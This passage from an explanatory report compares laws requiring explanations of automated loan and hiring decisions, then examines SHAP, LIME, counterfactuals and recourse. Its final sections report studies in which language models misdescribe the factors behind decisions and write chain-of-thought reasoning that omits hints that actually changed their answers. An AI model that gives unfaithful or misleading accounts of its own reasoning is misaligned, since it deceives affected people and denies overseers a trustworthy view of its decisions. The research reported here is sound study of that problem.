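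The act doesn't explicitly require organisations to give people reasons, but the attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 would. Those rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require an organisation to give the principal reasons, disclose any score that was among them and identify the data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord who doubles a tenant's deposit has to tell her that she scored 82 out of 100 for the risk of damaging the property, based on her rental history and credit score.

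Under the same draft, an organisation would break the law if it couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision. This would restore the position that the CFPB withdrew in 2025, but only in one state, and would extend it beyond credit. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that an employer couldn't use a tool whose supplier can't give the reasons for individual results.

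The revised draft that the attorney general's office issued on 6 October would presume that an output influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it and the outcome agreed with it, although the organisation could produce evidence to the contrary. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A careful reviewer may indeed reach the same answer as the machine independently, but only the organisation has the records that could show it. The British recruitment evidence also suggests that employers can't be relied on to classify their own processes correctly, and a presumption reduces that problem.

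Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude tools that only apply cutoffs people chose in advance. Depending on the wording, that could exempt the hypothetical lender's scorecard.

The final rules are due by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. The attorney general has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Nobody else can enforce these duties, because the act gives individuals no new right to sue. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises this and the act's many exemptions. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time employee. Until 2030, organisations will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before facing action.

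### Canada: more explanation for higher stakes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use a system to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, issued it in 2019 and has amended it several times. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire about its design and effects. The answers determine which of four levels the system falls under, from level I for brief and reversible effects to level IV for very serious and irreversible ones.

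In the original directive, the level determined how people would get an explanation. At level I, a department could publish a general account of common results, for example in an FAQ on its website. At level II it had to explain a refusal on request, and at levels III and IV it had to send an explanation with every refusal. Amendments in 2023 specified in more detail what an explanation includes: the system's role, the data, the criteria, the output, and a justification of the decision with the main factors behind it. As written, this requirement comes closer to what Górski wants than the EU's right does.

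At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision, and the department must still explain the system's part in it. The directive's weakness is that departments assess their own systems and no independent regulator hears complaints under it. Someone refused a benefit has to use the department's own appeal process or go to court.

The directive doesn't bind private companies. But since September 2023, a Quebec privacy law has required businesses to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated and, on request, to give the reasons and main factors behind it. If the invented lender operated in Quebec, the applicant could use this law only if no human took part in her refusal.

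### South Korea: duties on the operator, rights in older laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for screening loan and job applicants if those systems significantly affect people's rights. Companies that provide high-impact AI must tell users in advance that a product or service relies on AI. They must also have a plan for explaining, as far as is technically feasible, the system's results, the main criteria behind those results and its training data.

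That last condition makes the duty much easier to meet with an opaque model. A US lender that can't explain a refusal breaches Regulation B, whereas a Korean company might argue that a better explanation wasn't feasible. The act's duties also apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. Korean civil society groups have objected that a bank or employer that uses a bought-in system on its applicants may count as a mere user and owe them no duty. Fines are at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

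South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act would help a refused applicant more. Since March 2024, it has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision and reject the decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties. Since 2020, a separate law on credit information has given borrowers a right to an explanation of automated credit assessments and a chance to have them recalculated. The AI Basic Act adds information about systems in general, but rights over individual decisions mostly come from these older laws.

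### China, Brazil and India

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests. They can also refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Because the word "solely" appears only in the right to refuse, the right to an explanation may also cover decisions in which a human plays some part. The law doesn't specify what an explanation must contain. If a company rejects the request, the person can sue.

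Brazil's general data protection law lets people ask for a review of solely automated decisions, including those about their credit, and for clear information about the criteria and procedures used. Companies may withhold trade secrets, but the data protection authority can then audit the system for discrimination. Congress required a human to carry out the review, but the president vetoed that requirement in 2019, so the law doesn't prevent companies from automating the review.

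India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people no right to an explanation of automated decisions. It lets them obtain a summary of their data, correct it and complain. Organisations must also ensure that the data they use to make decisions about people are complete and accurate. Under rules issued in November 2025, most of these duties were to begin only in 2027. A refused borrower could then correct a wrongly recorded missed payment, but only if she already suspected it was the problem. Banking rules partly fill the gap, since India's central bank told banks in 2007 to state in writing the main reasons for rejecting a loan. As in the United States, a credit rule written without AI in mind offers the borrower more than the general law on data.

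### The designs compared

| Law | What triggers the duty | Does a human in the loop remove it? | What the organisation must explain | Automatic or on request | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Refusal of credit or other adverse action | No | The principal reasons | Automatic, or a notice of the right to ask | Federal regulators; applicants can sue |
| California (from January 2027) | Significant decision without human involvement | Yes, if the reviewer meets the three-part test | How the system works; afterwards, the output and its use | General notice automatic; details of the decision on request | State privacy regulator and attorney general |
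| Colorado (from January 2027) | Adverse decision that a system materially influenced | No, if the output still affected the outcome | The decision and the system's role; under the August draft rules, also the principal reasons | Automatic, with more on request | Attorney general only |
| Canada's federal directive | Federal administrative decision made or assisted by a system | No | At higher levels, the system's role, data, criteria and output, with a justification | Depends on the level of impact | Treasury Board; courts can review decisions |
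| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Supply of high-impact AI | Not automatically | Use of AI; results, criteria and training data where feasible | Notice automatic; no clear individual right to the rest | Science ministry |
| South Korea, Personal Information Protection Act | Fully automated decision | Yes | The decision and the criteria behind it | On request | Data protection authority |
| China | Automated decision with a major effect | Unclear | Not specified | On request | Cyberspace regulator and other authorities; courts |
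| Brazil | Solely automated decision that affects a person's interests | Yes | Criteria and procedures | On request | Data protection authority; courts |
| India, data protection act | No duty to explain | – | – | – | – |
| EU, GDPR | Solely automated significant decision | Yes, if meaningful | The procedure and principles actually applied | General information automatic; explanation of the decision on request | Data protection authorities; courts |
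| EU, AI Act, Article 86 (little or no effect yet) | Significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | No | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request | Market surveillance authorities |
| UK, Article 22C | Solely automated significant decision | Yes, if meaningful | Information about the decision | Automatic | ICO; courts |

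## How can a single decision be explained to the person it affects?

The laws on automated decisions require reasons, factors or an account of the procedure, but they rarely prescribe a method for producing them. A lender that uses an interpretable model can read the reasons off the formula. If the model is opaque, the lender has to infer them from how the model behaves, usually by dividing the score among the inputs or by searching for changes to the inputs that would have altered the outcome. Some institutions now also use language models to write up the results in plain language.

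### Reading the reasons off the model

The invented lender only has to put the applicant's figures into its formula and copy the results into a letter:

> You scored 370 and needed 400. You started with 300 points. Your income of £30,000 added 120, your three years at your current address added 30, and your two missed payments in the last year took off 80.

The software added up these same numbers to reach its decision, so the letter contains no estimates. Decisions by other interpretable models can be explained in much the same way. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, so the lender can tell the applicant which answers together led to the refusal. For example, she had missed two or more payments and had lived at her address for under four years.

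The lender still has to decide which facts count as reasons. Her three years at the address earned 30 points, so in one sense they helped her, but six years would have earned 60 and got her the loan. Whether her three years are a reason for the refusal depends on whom the lender compares her with. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that the official interpretation of US Regulation B suggests comparing a refused applicant with either narrowly accepted applicants or all applicants. It is unclear whether lenders use either comparison. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), US lenders typically choose the reasons for their letters with feature attribution software, which has a comparison built into it.

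### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution explains the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score. Suppose the lender's reference score is 490, which is the score of an applicant who earns £35,000, has missed no payments and has lived at the same address for five years.

| Input | Reference | Applicant | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £35,000 | £30,000 | −20 |
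| Missed payments in the last year | 0 | 2 | −80 |
| Years at current address | 5 | 3 | −20 |
| **Score** | **490** | **370** | **−120** |

The letter could say, "Compared with an applicant who earns £35,000, has no missed payments and has lived at the same address for five years, you lost 80 points for missed payments, 20 for income and 20 for time at your address."

The division is easy because each input adds its points regardless of the others. Suppose the lender takes a further 30 points from anyone who has both missed two or more payments and lived at their address for under four years. The applicant's score falls to 340, which is 150 below the reference. The penalty can't be assigned to either fact alone, since it would disappear if either changed.

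Complex models can contain thousands of such interactions. The usual way to divide their effects among the facts is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. The lender starts with the reference applicant, replaces that applicant's facts one at a time with the real applicant's, and records how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of the facts, then averages the changes for each fact.

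Three inputs can be changed in six orders. Changing income always lowers the score by 20 points. In three of the orders, the missed payments change before the address, so changing the address triggers the penalty. In the other three, changing the missed payments triggers it.

| Input | Missed payments change first | Address changes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Missed payments | −80 | −110 | −95 |
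| Years at address | −50 | −20 | −35 |
| **Total** | **−150** | **−150** | **−150** |

The two inputs therefore split the 30-point penalty equally. In symbols, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that already have the applicant's values, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the resulting score. The sum covers every set S that leaves out input *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input *i*, and the second is the change in the score when input *i* changes to the applicant's value. For missed payments the calculation is ⅓ × (−80) + ⅙ × (−80) + ⅙ × (−110) + ⅓ × (−110), which is −95.

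Pratama and Tseng (2026) note in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* that this is the only division that satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the whole gap, an absent input must get no share, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The shares still depend on the reference. The applicant's income counted 10 points in her favour when she was compared with the narrowly accepted applicants in the US example, but here it counts 20 against her. Both figures are correct, so a letter that gives only one should say who she is being compared with.

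The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so a model with 30 inputs has more than a billion. SHAP, software that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, made the method practical. It has a fast, exact calculation for models made of decision trees and uses sampling for others. It usually replaces the single reference applicant with a sample of past cases. Pratama and Tseng, for example, used 200 earlier loan applications.

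SHAP is now the standard method for explaining individual predictions from tables of data. In the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms were already using AI. Of those firms, 81% used some explainability method, according to *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The most popular methods were Shapley values and feature importance. Feature importance ranks a model's inputs by their overall influence, so it can't explain one person's result.

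An attribution can also understate a fact that matters to the applicant when that fact affects the decision through another input. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, whether someone had defaulted before ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs. The model relied heavily on a loan grade that a lender had assigned earlier, and the grade already reflected past defaults. A letter based on the attributions would cite the grade and leave out the default.

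LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, instead approximates how the model treats cases similar to the one being explained. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs them through the model. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. Applied to the original scorecard, this would recover the lender's own weights.

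With the 30-point penalty, the answer depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose the software varies only the number of missed payments and weights every copy equally. If it tries one, two and three missed payments, the best-fitting straight line falls by 55 points per missed payment. If it tries every number from zero to four, the line falls by 49 points. In the first case, the applicant might read, "For people like you, each missed payment lowers the score by about 55 points." But in the scorecard, a missed payment lowers the score by either 40 or 70 points.

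### What would have changed the decision

A company can explain a decision without revealing how its model works by giving a counterfactual explanation. This describes how the decision would have differed if certain facts about the person had been different and the rest had stayed the same. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who had recently argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation, proposed this approach with Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one in future.

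To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for an imaginary applicant x′ who is as similar as possible to the real applicant x but gets the desired score y′:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The model's score for the imaginary applicant is f(x′), so the first part measures how far that score is from the target. The second part, d, measures how different the two applicants are. The computer keeps raising the weight λ until the score is close enough to the target.

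Because pounds, payments and years have different units, the distance needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by its median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person in the data is from the middle value, and add up the results. Suppose this deviation is £10,000 for income, one for missed payments and two years for time at an address. These are the single changes that would get the applicant to 400 on the original scorecard:

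| Change | New score | Distance | Can she bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £7,500 more income | 400 | 0.75 | Perhaps |
| One fewer missed payment | 410 | 1 | No, but one will drop out of the count when it is a year old |
| Three more years at her address | 400 | 1.5 | Only by staying put for three years |

If the lender reports only the smallest change, the applicant will read, "If you had earned £37,500, we would have offered you a loan." Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, because the smallest may not be the most useful. Current software such as DiCE searches for a varied set. A better letter would therefore mention all three changes. Any one of them would be enough, so none is necessary. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), nearly all existing tools find sufficient changes like these, although necessary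 reasons are the other basic form of counterfactual explanation.

Counterfactuals can also expose discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small model on data about law students to predict their first-year grades, and then searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. For two Black students, the nearest counterfactual changed their race to white as well as their entrance exam score, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race played no part, because it describes only some of the facts a decision depends on.

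### A reason she can't act on

The applicant's missed payments cost her the most points, but if the lender's record is right, all she can do about them is wait.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) describes software that tests whether a person has recourse, meaning that they could reverse a model's decision by changing inputs within their control. The software rules out changes to inputs such as age, which the person cannot control, and lets some others change in only one direction, since someone can gain a doctorate but not lose one. It then finds the easiest permitted change that would reverse the decision, or proves that there is none.

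Even a simple, fully public model can leave people without recourse. In a test on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues traced the problem to an input that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one for recent defaults, which can change over time. The invented scorecard already counts only missed payments from the last year. If it counted them over a lifetime, the applicant would lose 80 points on every later application.

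The choice of training data also affects how hard it is for a refused applicant to get approved. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on people of all ages and another without anyone under 35. They measured the difficulty of a change by how many percentile places a person would have to move on an input, compared with other people. The typical refused young adult had to move at least 14 places on some input under the first model, and at least 66 under the second.

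Lists of reasons drawn from SHAP or LIME don't take any of this into account. Cheon and colleagues call the result "reasons without recourse". They built credit models from three public datasets and generated up to four reasons for each refusal, as a US lender would. With a simple model and data from the credit-scoring company FICO, 77.3% of the SHAP explanations and 92.7% of the LIME explanations named no input that could reverse the decision by itself. On the other two datasets, the SHAP figure was 46.8% and 100%. Better software could not have solved the whole problem, because 22.2% of the people the FICO-based model refused could not have reversed the decision at all. Another 41.0% could have reversed it with a single change, and 36.8% needed two or more.

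Cheon and colleagues propose choosing reasons by a responsiveness score, the share of a person's possible changes to one input that would lead to acceptance. If the invented lender considers one to ten more years at the address, eight of those ten changes would bring the applicant to at least 400, so time at the address scores 0.8. Missed payments score zero if she can't change them. In that case, a letter based on responsiveness scores would leave out missed payments, which SHAP would list first.

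She needs both kinds of information. A letter listing only what she can change would leave out the main reason for the refusal, so she could not dispute it. Barocas and colleagues warn that such advice might conceal that a decision depended mostly on a fixed characteristic such as race.

### What counterfactual advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind explanations that mention only a few inputs. The first is that each change to an input corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose the applicant follows the lender's advice by taking a job in another town that pays £7,500 more. She gains 30 points for income but loses 30 because she has just moved, so her score is still 370. If the lender advises her to earn more, it also needs to tell her to stay at the same address.

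The second assumption is that data about other people can show which change is smallest. If the incomes of another lender's customers varied half as much, the £7,500 rise would be a distance of 1.5 instead of 0.75. One fewer missed payment would then be the smallest change, even with the same scorecard and applicant. Neither distance measures how hard it would be for her to earn more.

Third, the advice doesn't reflect the rest of her life. She might need to move to care for a parent, or value a higher income for reasons unrelated to credit. A lender could tailor its advice to her health, family and plans, but only by collecting far more personal data.

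The fourth assumption is that the model stays the same and only accepts or refuses people. Lenders retrain their models, so someone who spends three years following the advice may find that the rules have changed. Wachter and colleagues have argued that lenders should honour a counterfactual as a promise even if the model has changed. Lenders also set interest rates, and advice that helps someone get an expensive loan may not help them get a cheap one. A lender could base its advice on whichever loan is more profitable.

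Advice can also fail if changing a figure in one direction doesn't always move the model's decision in one direction. Barocas and colleagues thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would reward people for earning less. Cheon and colleagues later found this in an experimental model they trained on public data. It would have accepted one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 only if that income fell by at least 581. Another applicant was using 99% of their available credit and would have been accepted at 66% but not at 55%. A letter giving only "income" or "use of available credit" as the reason would have misled these applicants. No lender was using this model, and a lender can require its own model never to penalise higher income.

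Listing more options would help with some of these problems, but it would also reveal more of the model. Anyone could work out from the three changes in the table that the invented lender treats a year at an address as equal to £2,500 of income.

### Letters written by language models

SHAP produces a list of inputs with numbers such as +0.135, which few loan applicants could interpret. Companies have long turned the highest-ranking inputs into standard phrases. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, financial institutions are now experimenting with language models that write explanations for call-centre staff, customer relationship managers and compliance officers, based on SHAP values, rules or policies. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes a software package that uses OpenAI's GPT to add text to SHAP's output, using plain names for the inputs and background information that the organisation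 supplies. *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a similar method for counterfactuals from DiCE.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe the usual procedure. The scoring model makes its prediction and SHAP calculates the shares. A language model then receives the person's details, the averages for people who were accepted, and the three inputs with the largest shares, along with instructions for writing the letter. One resulting letter told a loan applicant that the 48 months they had requested was far longer than the average of about 18 months among accepted applicants. It also said which facts had counted in their favour. For the invented applicant, the letter might read:

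> We could not offer you a loan because your score was below the level we require. The main reason was the two payments you missed in the last year. You also had a somewhat lower income, and had spent somewhat less time at your current address, than the applicants we compared you with.

The language model is supposed to translate the shares without altering them. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether five language models do this, using 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described whether a fact had helped or harmed the person in 98.6% of cases, and GPT-4.1 in 94.4%. Two small models did so in only 71.2% and 76.2% of cases.

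Most of these errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call "plausible falsehoods", in which the language model described a fact that had helped someone as a reason for the refusal, because that sounded more sensible. A reader would have no reason to doubt such a statement. In the loan data, for instance, having no checking account had counted in people's favour, but GPT-4o mini always got this wrong.

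The errors also affected some groups more than others. In the promotion data, GPT-4o mini correctly described the effect of the most important fact for 70% of men but only 37% of women. It misdescribed the effect of having one to five years' work experience, which more women than men had. Hiding people's sex from the language model did not solve such problems, because the errors were about work experience.

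The two most accurate models showed no such gaps in accuracy, but they treated groups differently in other ways. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given law school applicants' race, 38% of its letters for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants included a statement that race had played no part in the decision. The letters were limited to 250 words, so these statements left less room for the actual reasons. Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend using an accurate language model, withholding protected characteristics in most cases, and checking the letters for bias separately from the scoring model.

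Pratama and Tseng describe a worse failure by a much smaller language model, which they chose because it could run on the same ordinary hardware as the scoring system. An applicant with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow the same amount. The explanation listed the applicant's age, income and plan to start a business as factors against them, although all three had lowered the estimated risk. It left out the size of the loan, which had raised the risk most. The model made these errors even though its instructions were to translate the figures and not to draw its own conclusions. This single case doesn't show how often such errors happen.

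They propose three checks that software can run before a letter goes out:

1. The letter mentions only inputs that the language model was given.
2. It correctly describes whether each one helped or harmed the applicant.
3. It includes the input with the largest share.

If the letter fails, the lender sends a standard template instead. A letter to the invented applicant would fail the first check if it mentioned her age, the second if it praised her three years at the address, and the third if it left out the missed payments. The checks compare the letter only with the SHAP output, so they can't show whether that output describes the scoring model faithfully.

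Language models can also answer follow-up questions. In an example in *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), someone who has been refused a loan asks what would happen with a higher income. The system replies that at about $50,000 income might stop counting against them, but that the outcome would still depend on their credit score and debts. This answer is too vague to act on. The lender could instead have the software rerun the scoring model with the new income and report the result. The invented applicant would then learn that with an income of £50,000 she would score 450 and get the loan.

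Inferring the reasons for a decision and translating them are separate tasks, and *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tests language models on each. A language model's account of its own decision also needs checking. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats such accounts as unverified claims and compares them with SHAP values for the same decisions. This comparison is possible when the file consists of named facts that software can vary one at a time, but each SHAP explanation requires running the language model many times. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that the counterfactuals language models give for their own decisions are unreliable. A lender can test a counterfactual by giving the altered application to the same model in a new conversation.

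### Which methods suit the AI Act

The AI Act doesn't name any of these techniques, so Sovrano and colleagues rated ten of them on qualities they believe the Act's explanation duties require. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, these are faithfulness, robustness (similar cases get similar explanations that are hard to manipulate) and brevity. Each quality counts equally towards the overall score.

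| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Shares of the score | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short rule that nearly always leads to the same decision | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | A set of rules, chosen with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
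| LIME | A local approximation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The study lists SHAP, Anchors and RuleSHAP as the top three. The DiCE and LIME rows come from applying the study's formula to its published ratings, which ties DiCE with RuleSHAP. SHAP also ranks first for the instructions that providers must give deployers and for the technical documentation. The ranking for technical documentation excludes Anchors and DiCE because they can explain only individual cases.

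These scores are expert judgements, not measurements. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT draft the scores, then changed all of them after reviewing the research. They say a high score doesn't prove compliance. SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness applies to exact Shapley values, and the approximations that many models need may deserve a lower score. The ranking also leaves out interpretable models that make the decision themselves, so a lender can't use it to judge whether a scorecard would satisfy Article 86 more easily.

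SHAP rates higher than counterfactuals because of its faithfulness and robustness, but the ratings don't measure whether an explanation helps someone get a different result. A lender that also wants to meet the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has good reason to combine SHAP with counterfactuals, because the Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual could be enough in a case like CK's. If a loan officer made the final decision, the explanation must also include the officer's reasons, which none of the ten methods can provide.

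## Do the explanations describe what the system really did?

Suppose the invented lender wants to tell the refused applicant the main reason for its decision. Feature attribution software compares her with a reference applicant, whom the lender chooses. The lender would accept both of the reference applicants below.

| Applicant's facts | Share, compared with someone who has £45,000, two missed payments and five years (score 450) | Share, compared with someone who has £30,000, one missed payment and three years (score 410) |
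|---|---|---|
| Income of £30,000 | −60 | 0 |
| Two missed payments | 0 | −40 |
| Three years at her address | −20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−80** | **−40** |

The letter would cite her income if the lender used the first reference, and only her missed payments if it used the second. Both calculations are correct, so the "main reason" depends on the choice of reference, which she never sees. If the lender's record is wrong and she missed only one payment, correcting it would get her the loan, but a letter about her income gives her no reason to check the record.

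### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the system actually did. An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible, meaning that it sounds reasonable, because people judge it by their own idea of how a sensible decision-maker would think. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions the possibility that a model predicts disease from a watermark on an X-ray. An explanation that cited shadows on the lung would then be false, but a doctor would find it far more convincing than the true one.

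Faithfulness is hard to test directly because nobody can see the true reasons for an opaque model's decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a practical standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the system will do in similar cases. The letter about income does badly by this standard, because a reader would expect one fewer missed payment to make no difference, when it would reverse the decision. An explanation can therefore mislead people about the system even if every statement in it is true.

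### Methods that disagree

The choice of software affects the explanation, as does the choice of reference. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six attribution methods to the same predictions. Two were LIME and a version of SHAP, and the other four were based on how quickly the output changes when an input changes slightly. The data contained seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants and twenty facts about each of 1,000 German loan applicants.

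The researchers trained a neural network, a common kind of opaque model, on the defendants' data. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, facts that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more about the loan applicants, perhaps because there were more facts to rank.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often come across disagreements between explanations. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against it. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, practitioners either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

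The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. On the invented scorecard, LIME would show that each missed payment lowers the score by 40 points, while SHAP with the £45,000 reference gives missed payments no share. Both results are true, but an applicant who reads "the main reason" can't tell which measure the lender used.

Engineers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it more often, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes. The lender would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods with the same weakness can agree on a misleading explanation.

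### What an attribution cannot guarantee

In SHAP and some other methods, the shares add up to the whole gap in the score, and each input's share depends on that input alone if inputs don't interact. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for reasonably flexible models, someone who sees only the shares from any method with these two properties can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about what would happen if an input changed.

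The invented lender can show why. Model A below is its scorecard. Model B treats income differently but is otherwise the same.

| Income | Points under model A | Points under model B |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 120 | 120 |
| £35,000 | 140 | 100 |
| £37,500 | 150 | 120 |
| £45,000 | 180 | 180 |

The applicant's income has a share of −60 under both models when she is compared with someone on £45,000, so she can't tell from that figure which model she is dealing with. Under model A, earning £5,000 more would gain her 20 points, and earning £7,500 more would get her the loan. Under model B, earning £5,000 more would lose her 20 points, and earning £7,500 more would leave her on 370.

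The theorem doesn't apply to a linear model such as the scorecard, in which each extra pound or missed payment always has the same effect. For complex models, it shows that the shares alone guarantee nothing about the effect of a change, but not that SHAP usually misleads people. Bilodeau and colleagues did, however, also find failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. To advise the applicant about income, the lender would rerun her file at £31,000, £32,000 and so on, and report the results.

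*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a second proof, with every step checked by computer, that no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose a lender's model uses both income and rent, and customers with high incomes nearly always pay high rents. Two versions of the model could then predict equally well, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on rent. A ranking faithful to each version has to change if retraining replaces one version with the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one version, and a ranking that leaves the two inputs unordered is incomplete. If the lender retrains the model between March and April, two applicants with identical files could receive letters giving different main reasons, and both letters could be accurate.

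### When the lender and the applicant want different things

A software engineer who gets two conflicting explanations wants the true answer and can investigate further. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this kind of cooperative setting with a loan refusal. The applicant may want to use the explanation to challenge the lender, so the lender would prefer an explanation that gives the applicant no grounds for a challenge.

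They argue that people can base trust or action on an explanation only if it is true. But a complex model's decision generally has several defensible explanations rather than a single true reason. These vary with the method, its settings and the reference group, and the lender picks one. The lender can also deliberately mislead. A person who explains herself badly to a colleague loses the colleague's trust over time, but an applicant usually deals with the lender once and can't compare its explanations with anyone else's.

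Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations computed after the decision are unsuitable for meeting legal duties in such settings. That seems too strong for counterfactual explanations. Anyone who can run the model can check whether "With one missed payment, you would have scored 410" is true. The lender still chooses which counterfactuals to mention, but it has less freedom than when it chooses "the main reason". The argument is strongest where the law requires only the main factors and nobody outside the organisation can run the model. It applies even to an honest lender, which makes the same choices without noticing if it leaves its software on the default settings.

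### How researchers test a language model's reasons

Language models raise the problem in a different form, because they can write their own explanations. Many now produce a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. This passage may leave out something that affected the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it. Researchers have four main ways to check for this.

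| Test | What researchers do | Evidence that the stated reasons are unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer | The answer follows the hint, but the reasons don't mention it |
| Edited reasoning | Insert a mistake into the chain of thought, or delete a step | The answer stays the same |
| Altered input | Change one fact in the file | The decision changes, but the reasons don't cite the fact |
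| Prediction | Ask an observer to predict the model's answer in a similar case, with and without the explanation | The explanation doesn't help, or makes the prediction worse |

None of these tests examines the model's internal workings, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing another. For example, the reasons might mention a planted hint but omit that the applicant's religion affected the decision.

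### What the tests have found

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues used the planted-hint test on language models. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) recounts that they could change a model's answer by suggesting a wrong one, or by reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, without any corresponding change in its stated reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the reasoning instead and found that the answer depended heavily on it in some tasks and little in others.

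Developers then began training "reasoning models" to work through problems at length before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that three of these were much more likely than older models to describe the hints that influenced them. But they still left out many hints. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

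Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. When a hint influenced their answers, the models mentioned it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. About 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, according to a keyword count, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. A refused applicant would normally receive only the final answer. These percentages are rough, because three ways of scoring the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

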